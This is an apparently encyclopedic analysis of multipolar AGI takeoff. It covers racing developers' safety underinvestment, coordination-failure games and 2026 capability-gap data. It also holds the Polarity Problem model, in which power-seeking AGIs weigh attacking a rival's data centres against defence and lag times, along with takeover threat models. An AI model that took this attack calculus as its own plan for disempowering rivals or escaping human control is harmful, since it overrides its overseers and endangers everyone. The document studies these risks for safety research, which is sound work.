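# Cooperation failures when many developers build AGI

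## What a multipolar takeoff is, and the argument step by step

A multipolar takeoff is a period of very rapid growth in the power of artificial intelligence (AI) during which several developers or AI systems hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. In a unipolar takeoff, one developer or system gains power that no one else can check. Some researchers argue that a multipolar takeoff carries its own danger of existential catastrophe. Competing companies and states may cut back on safety, more systems create more chances for something to go wrong, and systems that work exactly as their owners wish may still do ruinous harm to one another and to bystanders. Others, including the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, think several powers are safer than one. Their draft *The Polarity Problem* compares the two kinds of outcome.

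### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which requires a system to be at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and able to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods.

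A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, whether slowly or quickly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the word more narrowly, for the time from when an AGI first exists until it is at large and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. They also apply "unipolar" and "multipolar" to outcomes, which can differ from how a takeoff begins. For example, a takeoff that begins with five comparable developers may end with one of them dominant.

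A takeoff would be unipolar if, for example, one company's AI began to do the company's research, pulled years ahead of every competitor within months, and disabled the competitors' data centres before they could respond. It would be multipolar if, say, three American companies and two Chinese ones reached AGI in the same year, and each could hurt the others, in the market or by cyberattack, but none could shut the others down.

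The company in the unipolar example has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined it as enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination". It is hard to say how large a lead that takes, even in hindsight. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book led by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant suggested the United States of 1945 as an example, since it was the only country with atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany, and that a few ruined cities would not have crippled it. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world in this way, a small group inside it would have found that hard to do. For AI,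 the size of the gap between rivals may matter more than how advanced the leading system is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a very advanced system might let its owner dominate rivals who have only today's AI, yet give little power over rivals one step behind.

A principal is the person, company or state on whose behalf an AI system acts. A system is aligned if it tries to do what its principal intends, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Alignment in this sense concerns only a system and its own principal, so a system that helps a company wreck a competitor is aligned if the company wants the competitor wrecked. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes this relation as delegation and classifies cases by the number of principals, then the number of systems. One person or well-organised institution with one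 system is "single/single" delegation, and many principals with many systems is "multi/multi". According to the paper, most technical safety research up to 2020 dealt with the single/single case.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Critch and Krueger consider only extinction, because it is easier to agree on what counts as extinction than on what counts as a badly flawed future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a lower threshold, calling a risk "catastrophic" if it could kill at least 100 million people or do something comparably bad. Evidence for a disaster on that scale is not by itself evidence for an existential one.

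### Where the argument came from

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a "singleton" as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be an AI or a world government. "Multipolar" became the label for worlds without a singleton.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman formalised the racing part of the argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They modelled teams that skimp on safety to finish first, and found that more teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger. Only the winner's precautions matter in their model, because only the winner builds an AI. The model therefore covers carelessness on the way to AGI, but not what happens once many AGIs exist together. In his 2014 book, Bostrom discussed both the race and whether its winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and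 argued for collaboration. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a summary from the same reading group, the expected benefits of collaboration included slower progress, more sharing of safety ideas and less damage from conflict over the race.

Critch and Krueger shifted attention from the number of competitors to the number of systems and overseers. Their "multiplicity thesis" is that soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful system, there will probably be incentives to create many systems with many overseers. They give four reasons: outsiders will want a share of control, the creators may disagree about how to use their invention, the creators can make money by selling copies, and other research groups that see what the system can do will try to reproduce it. Critch went further in 2021 with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*,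 which tells stories of human extinction not caused by any single person, company or machine.

### The six premises

Put together, the argument has six premises.

1. Several developers reach AGI close together, so that none gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Rivalry makes each developer spend too little on safety.
3. Developers, and the governments above them, cannot restrain one another in time.
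4. When many systems are in use and each has a small chance of failing, some failure is likely.
5. One failure, or a few, can be beyond repair.
6. Even systems that do what their principals intend can interact disastrously.

The multiplicity thesis somewhat supports premise 1, but less than it may seem to, because it concerns incentives, and a developer that already held a decisive strategic advantage could forbid the copying and imitation. Whether several developers reach AGI at about the same time depends on how far apart they are and how fast the leader is progressing at that point.

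On premise 2, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of the danger does not keep players careful, because each player suffers the catastrophe no matter who causes it and so gains no safety by letting a rival go first.

Premise 3 is partly a claim about how AI development is structured. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists the independent actors involved (laboratories, technology companies, universities, nations, open-source communities) and observes that none of them can coordinate the whole alone. That is plainly true, but they might still be able to do it together, and there are historical cases on both sides. Critch and Krueger cite two successes: the Montreal Protocol, in which states agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the technical standards of the internet, which a body with no formal hierarchy settled by rough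 consensus. They also cite two failures: the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' use of trading algorithms led to a sudden plunge in share prices, and the First World War, in which commanders had not adapted to the machine gun. The Montreal Protocol came 14 years after the scientific discovery behind it. An optimist would call that quick for diplomacy, but it would be too slow for a takeoff that lasted two years, which is why premise 3 includes the words "in time".

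How much premise 4 matters depends on premise 5. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) considers the objection that spreading capability over many agents multiplies the points of failure. It replies that a single aligned system is itself a single point of failure, with no redundancy and no outside check if its alignment turns out to be subtly wrong. This reply works if the other systems can contain or repair the damage from one that fails. If one failure can wipe everyone out, redundancy doesn't help and each additional system adds risk.

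Premise 6 does not assume any technical fault. The flash crash again illustrates this on a small and recoverable scale, since the harm arose from the interaction of several firms' programs. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar position from a model of one AGI facing one human authority. It recommends treating the alignment of each AGI as an absolute prerequisite, but probably not a sufficient one, because human factions might still turn their AGIs on one another and the AGIs might compete among themselves.

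### Two routes to catastrophe

The premises describe two routes to disaster. In the accident route (premises 1 to 5), several developers reach AGI at about the same time, rivalry makes them careless, nobody can restrain them, one of their many systems fails, and the failure is beyond repair. In the interaction route (premises 1, 3 and 6), the disaster comes from what the systems do to each other, even if developers are careful and every system serves its principal faithfully. This route still requires premise 3, because principals who could restrain one another could also agree on rules for how their systems deal with each other.

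Refuting one route may therefore leave the other intact. If everyone used a reliable alignment method, that would rule out accidents caused by misaligned systems, but the interaction route would remain. Proof that aligned systems always settle their disputes peacefully would rule out the interaction route but not the accident route. Only an objection to premise 1 or premise 3 applies to both.

To illustrate how much this matters, suppose that each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the rest. The chance that all five premises of the accident route hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, and the chance that all three premises of the interaction route hold is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The chance that at least one complete route holds is about 58 per cent. This is well below the sum of the two because the routes share premises 1 and 3, and it could never exceed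 64 per cent, the chance that both shared premises are true. Refuting premise 6 would lower the figure to 33 per cent, and refuting premise 1 would lower it to zero. These are the chances that the premises are true, not the chances of catastrophe. Premises 5 and 6 are only claims about what *can* happen, so anyone who accepts all six premises accepts that the risk is raised but still has to estimate its size.

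Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for a similar independence among a longer list of five catastrophic risks: takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of aligned AGI by whoever controls it, preventive war against a country about to acquire it, a cascade of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that individually behave as intended. They argue that the five rest on different enough assumptions that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others, and that technical alignment by itself eliminates only the misaligned takeover. They add in a note that evidence against some of the risks may even be evidence for others. For instance, learning that AGI will not seize power for itself might raise one's estimate of the chance that people will misuse it.

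Critch and Krueger's classification divides cases differently from the two routes. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change. In their usage, a prepotent technology is also "misaligned" if humanity could not survive the result, regardless of what anyone intended. They then sort the ways such a technology could come into use. If no single team was primarily responsible, they call the event *uncoordinated development*. If one team was responsible, they ask whether it overlooked the system's prepotence, overlooked its misalignment, lost control of its release, or released it on purpose.

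Critch and Krueger give an example of uncoordinated development involving two groups. Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages an online service for machine-learning developers. The system is not prepotent, because it lacks some key cognitive ability. At about the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns of the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent, though nobody has tried to align the combined result with human survival. Some members of each group might see the danger and carry on anyway, much as countries keep emitting carbon because each follows its own economic interest. The case resembles the interaction route because the danger comes from combining two products that were tolerable separately, but it ends like the accident route, with one system that nobody can stop. A safety review inside either group could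 easily miss this danger, so Critch and Krueger call for assessments of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination.

They treat unsafe development races separately, as a social condition that makes every type of event on their list more likely. Hurried teams divert resources from safety and have less time to secure their systems against theft or accidental release. A military group that expects to lose the race might deploy a dangerous system in desperation.

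### Coordination failure as a game

Premises 2 and 3 together describe a coordination failure, an outcome that all parties like less than one they could have reached by acting together. Two simple models from game theory show how this can happen. In both, developers A and B each choose to be careful or to rush. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher numbers are better.

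**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rushing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no party gains by changing only its own choice. Each gets 2, when each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

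**Assurance game**

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by matching B's choice, getting 4 instead of 3 by being careful if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 by rushing if B rushes. In the two Nash equilibria where each party makes a definite choice, either both are careful or both rush. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from rushing, so being careful is better when *p* is above one half. Two developers who both prefer mutual restraint can therefore still end up in a race solely because they mistrust each other.

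The difference matters because the two games call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by rushing even when it trusts its rival to be careful, so only a change in the payoffs will alter its choice. With the numbers above, any penalty on rushing larger than 1 makes care the better option whatever its rival does. In the assurance game, good information may be enough, since a developer that can see its rival being careful wants to be careful too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same distinction between verification, which lets each side see what the other is doing, and enforcement, which makes breaking an agreement less attractive.

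Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, depends on whether racing alone is worth more to them than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma, which they attribute to advocates of racing, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. They lower the mutual race to 1 because of the risks it brings, and racing alone to 3 because a lead may not yield a decisive strategic advantage. They then raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own, and only this last change produces an assurance game. Before it, racing is, as they say, no longer strictly better than restraint, but it is also never worse, since it gives the same payoff if the rival holds back and a higher one if the rival races. Their case for the assurance game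 thus depends on real gains from cooperation, or on a belief that even a lone racer runs a grave risk of disaster. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact figures.

Believing that a mutual race would be worse would not by itself create an assurance game. If both sides thought racing each other was worse than being left behind, each would do best to give way to a rival that was determined to race. Each would then have a motive to look determined, as in the game of chicken.

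Both tables have two players, and assurance is harder to achieve with more. Suppose one developer rushing is enough to remove the benefit of care for everyone else. Under the assurance payoffs above, care is then worthwhile only if the chance that *all* the others are careful exceeds 50 per cent. A single rival must therefore be careful with a probability above 50 per cent. If there are four rivals who decide independently, each must be careful with a probability above 84 per cent, and if there are nine, above 93 per cent.

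## How many developers there will be, and how close together

Premise 1 holds only if several developers reach AGI too close together for any of them to dominate. "Many AGIs" can mean many developers, many trained models or many copies of one model, but only the number of developers directly affects whether the premise holds. If one company ran a million copies of a single AGI and nobody else had anything comparable, the takeoff would be unipolar.

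### Developers, models and copies

In 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, counted 72 projects in 37 countries working on AGI. The count included small groups with little chance of building it first, and far fewer developers are near the front. The research institute Stanford HAI (2026) placed six companies in the top tier of the Arena ranking in March 2026: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two answers to the same question. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In late May 2026, at least seven companies had a model within ten ECI points of the best one: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Together, the two lists include nine companies, five American and four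 Chinese.

There are many more models than companies. Seven of these companies released at least 23 models between January and May 2026, according to Epoch's data. Some of these models are probably close relatives, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so there were fewer independent training efforts than models.

The number of copies is larger still. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a task with tools such as a code editor. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 45 an hour each. The count of 30,000 excludes copies run by Anthropic's customers, so the worldwide total must be far higher. It is also a poor guide to how many powers there are, because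 all 30,000 agents worked for one company.

### How close the leaders are

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no model has led for as long since. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by Epoch's count, the lead changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026 and the median model led for about seven weeks.

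Those 17 changes are between models, so they can include a company overtaking itself. Globaia, which runs an online tracker built on Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes between companies over a longer period, starting with GPT-4. At least five of the 17 were therefore probably a developer replacing its own model, and the average company held the lead for roughly ten weeks or more, which is still short. This also limits how far behind the next leader could have been, since a rival that passes a ten-week-old model has reached that model's level at most ten weeks late, going by release dates.

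Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a one-point gap corresponds to roughly three and a half weeks. In late May 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1, which puts the other three about two to three and a half months behind. But the uncertainty range for OpenAI's model ran from about 156 to 167, so some of these gaps may not be real. In the Arena ranking of March 2026, the leading company was 22 points ahead of the fourth. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the leader's answer to the fourth's about 53 per cent of the time.

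Developers further back are months behind. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch calculated the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. If the open model had to beat the older leader's score outright, the lag would be six months. Even that may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading companies do not always release their best systems. Epoch also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

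All these figures describe systems that fall short of AGI. They support premise 1 only if developers stay about this close together until AGI arrives and a lead of a few weeks or months is then too small to exploit.

### How much a lead is worth: the Polarity Problem model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of that second condition. It imagines two AGIs that seek power and act on their own, and it uses four lengths of time:

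- Takeoff time (TT) is how long an AGI's takeoff lasts, in their narrower sense of a period that ends once it can attack or defend.
- Lag time (LT) is the delay between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the first AGI then needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers any rival without a defence.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the second AGI needs, after its own takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

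If the clock starts with the first AGI's takeoff, its attack comes at TT + AT and the second AGI's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The first AGI wins if its attack comes sooner. Takeoff time is the same for both and cancels out, which leaves a simple condition for a unipolar outcome:

AT < LT + DT

Suppose the lag is 49 days, the median time that recent models have spent on top, and a defence takes 10 days. An attack that takes 30 days would succeed easily, because the defence wouldn't be ready until day 59. To save itself, the second AGI has to defend faster than the first attacks, because it also has to make up the lag.

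Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to the possible orders. In their example, a person expects the lag to be months and attacks and defences to take days, with defences taking about half as long as attacks.

| Order, longest first | Outcome | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | Unipolar | 0.70 |
| LT, DT, AT | Unipolar | 0.20 |
| DT, AT, LT | Unipolar | 0.01 |
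| DT, LT, AT | Unipolar | 0.01 |
| AT, LT, DT | Depends on whether AT exceeds LT + DT | 0.04 |
| AT, DT, LT | Depends on whether AT exceeds LT + DT | 0.04 |

This person should put the chance of a unipolar outcome at 92 per cent or more. But if the lag averages 15 days, the attack time 30 days and the defence time 3 days, each with a small spread, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

The crux is therefore how long the lag is relative to the time an attack takes. Seven weeks is a long time if an AGI can cripple a rival's data centres in a weekend, but a short time if it must first build factories or an army. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use an example from computer security to argue that attacks may well be faster than defences, at least at first. If a program has 100 flaws and each side has found one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker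 is about to use. If the defender has found and fixed 95 of them, the attacker usually fails. Defence may thus have the advantage once both sides have invested heavily, but a system that has only just finished its takeoff may not have had time to do so.

An AGI that could win will not necessarily attack. In a second version of the model, each system weighs its chance of winning against how bad failure would be. If it values victory at 10, leaving its rival alone at 6 and a failed attack at 0, it attacks only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than doing nothing, it attacks whenever it thinks it has any chance of winning. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will nearly always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

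Attack also becomes less attractive if an AGI does not know whether it is first, or if there are more than two systems. An AGI that comes second can attack successfully only if AT + LT < DT, which is a much harder condition to meet. With more than two systems, the leader has to beat every rival. If it had a 92 per cent chance against each, independently, it would beat four rivals 72 per cent of the time and nine rivals 47 per cent of the time. But assuming independence probably overstates the effect of extra rivals. If attacks are quick, they will be quick against everybody, and a leader that can beat its nearest rival can probably beat the ones further behind. The extra rivals then help mainly by forcing the leader to divide its resources.

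The model leaves out bargaining and treats every attack as either a complete success or a complete failure. It also assumes that the AGIs themselves decide whether to attack. If an AGI serves a company or government, that principal has to be willing to order the attack, and some would refuse even if they were sure of winning.

### How a small lead could grow

Bostrom argued in 2014 that a modest lead can become decisive if progress speeds up during the takeoff. In his example, quoted by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a "crossover point", after which the AI itself drives most further progress. It then takes only three more months to reach strong superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A second project, six months behind, reaches the crossover point in month 15, three months after the first has reached strong superintelligence.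 In the simple Polarity Problem model, the shape of the takeoff makes no difference because only the timing of attack and defence matters. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open whether relative strength would be a better guide.

Suppose two developers follow the same path seven weeks apart. If they improve by 15 ECI points a year, the follower is two points behind. If AI-run research doubles that pace, the gap grows to four points, and at ten times the pace it is 20 points, about the difference between the GPT-4o of November 2024 and GPT-5. The follower would still reach each level seven weeks after the leader if the leader left it alone, but in the meantime it would face a far stronger opponent.

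Such a speed-up has probably begun. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's range was wide, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and AI itself was probably responsible for most of the gain, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, less than a year away. But by Anthropic's own figures, Claude did not yet work without people in any area of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. It led 26 per cent of that work, up from less than 1 per cent in February,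 according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

When researchers work faster, overall progress speeds up by less, partly because experiments still need computing time. A post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. It disputes a much more cautious estimate from Anthropic, which implied that they would have to work closer to 40 times as fast. If Anthropic is right, a lead in AI-run research is a much smaller advantage than the number of agents would suggest.

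The cost of computing power could also reduce the number of developers, if only one or two companies could afford the next generation of models. So far it has kept followers from taking the lead, but they have still been able to match the leaders' earlier results. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 had six and a half months earlier, and was trained with about one eighty-sixth of the computation, according to Epoch's estimates, which are speculative for American models. Matching a known result takes much less computation than reaching it first. That may matter less once AI does the research, because a company with ten times the computing power can then run ten times as many AI researchers.

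Secrecy makes leads harder to see and may make them longer. thezvi quotes another commentator, Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have more powerful models internally than the ones they sell. A developer that looks level with its rivals may privately be months ahead. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

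While the leading developers are so close together, a merger between two of them would do little to widen the gap to the next. If Anthropic and xAI, first and second in the Arena ranking of March 2026, had merged, Google would still have been only nine rating points behind. A government takeover could widen the gap much more. If the United States put all its leading developers under one command, the nearest rival would be Chinese, and the lag would grow from weeks to about seven months, the average between the two countries. In the Polarity Problem model, the combined American project could then succeed with an attack that took seven months.

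The US government has already used some power over a leading developer. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch's index by one point. The company then suspended access to it and to Claude Mythos 5 after a US government directive, the news site ProPakistani reported. A government that can take the best model off the market is at least partway to deciding who may use it, though this was not a takeover.

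### What spreads capability

Open-weight models limit how far behind anyone with enough hardware can fall. While they trail the best closed models by four to six months, even a country with no AI laboratory of its own can run models that would have been among the world's best half a year ago. This limit lasts only as long as companies keep publishing weights, and a developer that nears AGI, or its government, may decide to stop.

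People who change jobs take what they know with them. Meta assembled a new laboratory in mid-2025, largely from competitors' staff, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored within three points of the leading model, which put it about two months behind. Published methods also help rivals catch up, because a developer that knows what succeeded does not have to pay for the experiments that failed. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap makes sense only if other developers could follow one.

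Theft could close the gap fastest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A rival that stole the leader's model would almost close the gap in model quality overnight. But the theft would not give the rival the data centres to run as many copies, and a leader whose research was moving at ten times today's pace would soon have a better model.

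A lead in AI may also matter less than it seems. Rendall and colleagues discuss the fear that a superintelligent system could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, and so neutralise its nuclear weapons. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that such efforts could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, nuclear-armed states could not easily dominate one another even with a long lead in AI. This would protect only states with nuclear weapons, not a company whose rival wants to shut it down.

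Based on evidence up to late 2026, I would not extrapolate very far from how close developers are today. Knowledge still spreads between them within months, which is fast enough for premise 1 to hold if takeoff lasts years. If takeoff lasts months, or if attacks take only days, the same delays could leave one winner.

### What convergence on one leader would look like

A widening gap in points is weak evidence that one developer is pulling ahead, because the gap also widens when the whole field speeds up. The number of months rivals take to catch up is more informative. If one company's models stayed on top through several rounds of rivals' releases, and each rival took longer to match them than the last time, the field would be converging on a single leader. One long lead is not enough to show this, since GPT-4 led for a year before others caught up.

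Different rates of progress would give an earlier warning that one developer was pulling ahead. If the leader gained 30 points a year and the next developer gained 15, the gap would grow each year by as much as the follower gains in a year. METR's study covers only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether the doubling happened at one company or at all of them. Repeating the study at OpenAI and Google would show this. Similar speed-ups at all three would mean that the leaders were staying close together.

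There are slight signs of a gap between the leading group and everyone else. Open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months in early 2026. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model's lead over the best open one in the Arena grew from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026. Both changes are small, and they suggest fewer contenders rather than a single one.

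The public rankings could miss the most dangerous case, in which a company keeps its best system for its own research and releases models about as good as its rivals'. It would look like one of several equals until it chose to reveal its lead. To know that it had moved ahead, outsiders would need to see its internal test results and how much of its computing power went to research instead of customers.

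## Why rival developers spend too little on safety

Developers who are only weeks apart have a reason to hurry, since a small gain in speed can change who comes first. According to premise 2, this rivalry makes each of them spend too little on safety, meaning less than they would choose if they could all decide together. By that definition, the premise can hold even if the developers care only about themselves.

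### Trading safety for speed

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. That closes the whole gap between the least and most capable teams if μ is 1, but only a quarter of it if μ is 4.

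A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity is 0 if a team does not mind who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. In equilibrium they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

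- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so it gains ε*es*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/*n*.

The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if μ is at least *en*. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose *s* = 0.2 and the risk is 80 per cent. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe, while the gain from cutting a corner stays the same.

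The teams gain nothing by taking this risk. Because they all cut safety equally, each of two teams still wins half the time, but its expected payoff is 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both chose complete safety. With less enmity (*e* = 0.5), two teams choose complete safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 60 per cent.

### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the risk of disaster calculated from their formulas.

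| What each team knows | μ = 1, *e* = 1: two teams | μ = 1, *e* = 1: five teams | μ = 4, *e* = 0.5: two teams | μ = 4, *e* = 0.5: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

When all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With μ = 1, the average gap is a third for two teams and a sixth for five, which gives the 67 and 83 per cent in the table.

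Information about capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when skimping on safety would decide the race. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, teams without this information take full precautions, because skimping would decide the race too rarely to justify the danger. But if teams can see one another's capabilities, the top two may find that they are almost level, and the leader then drops nearly all its precautions to stay ahead.

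The table has one exception to the rule that more teams are more dangerous. With μ = 4, *e* = 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. By their formula, however, competition also raises the capability below which a team skimps, from 1.5 with two teams to 3 with five. The winner therefore skimps more often with five teams (24 per cent of the time) than with two (14 per cent), but the average risk when it does is one in six instead of one in three. The exception is narrow, since under the same conditions the risk is lowest with three or four teams, at 3.1 per cent, and six teams are already more dangerous than two, at 6.4 per cent.

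In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery, Park and Trager object that even the smallest lead decides who wins in this model. In their own two-player model, luck also affects who wins, and public information is then often safer than private information. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this can outweigh the harm done when others learn that they are close. But the leading developers in 2026 were close and could see one another's test scores, which is the situation in which public information does the most harm.

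Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. The more the overall risk depends on the loser's precautions, the more dangerous the race becomes. Losers tend to be weaker developers who have taken fewer precautions, and each developer is tempted to rely on the other's caution. This version is closer to a multipolar takeoff, in which the second and third AGIs are also built.

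*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that a smaller prize for the winner has the same effect as less enmity. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If they pledge two-thirds of the prize to causes that they value half as highly as keeping the money, their effective enmity halves. With μ = 1, *e* = 1 and public capabilities, the risk with two teams then falls from 67 to 42 per cent.

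### When developers copy what works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who tend to imitate whoever is doing best rather than calculate an equilibrium. Unsafe developers skip the precautions that safe ones pay for and work *v* times as fast, but each has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its winnings.

Suppose the final prize is close and much larger than any income along the way. Suppose also that an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one (*v* = 1.5) and has a 60 per cent chance of losing its winnings (*p* = 0.6). Two safe developers finish together and each get 0.5, measured as a share of the prize per unit of time. An unsafe developer beats a safe one in two-thirds of the normal time, which would be worth 1.5, but it has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping the prize, so its expected payoff is 0.6.

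| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.6 |
| **A is unsafe** | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is 0.7 instead, an unsafe developer gets only 0.45 against a safe rival, and the game becomes an assurance game. Imitation still leads to unsafe development, because an unsafe developer does better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals.

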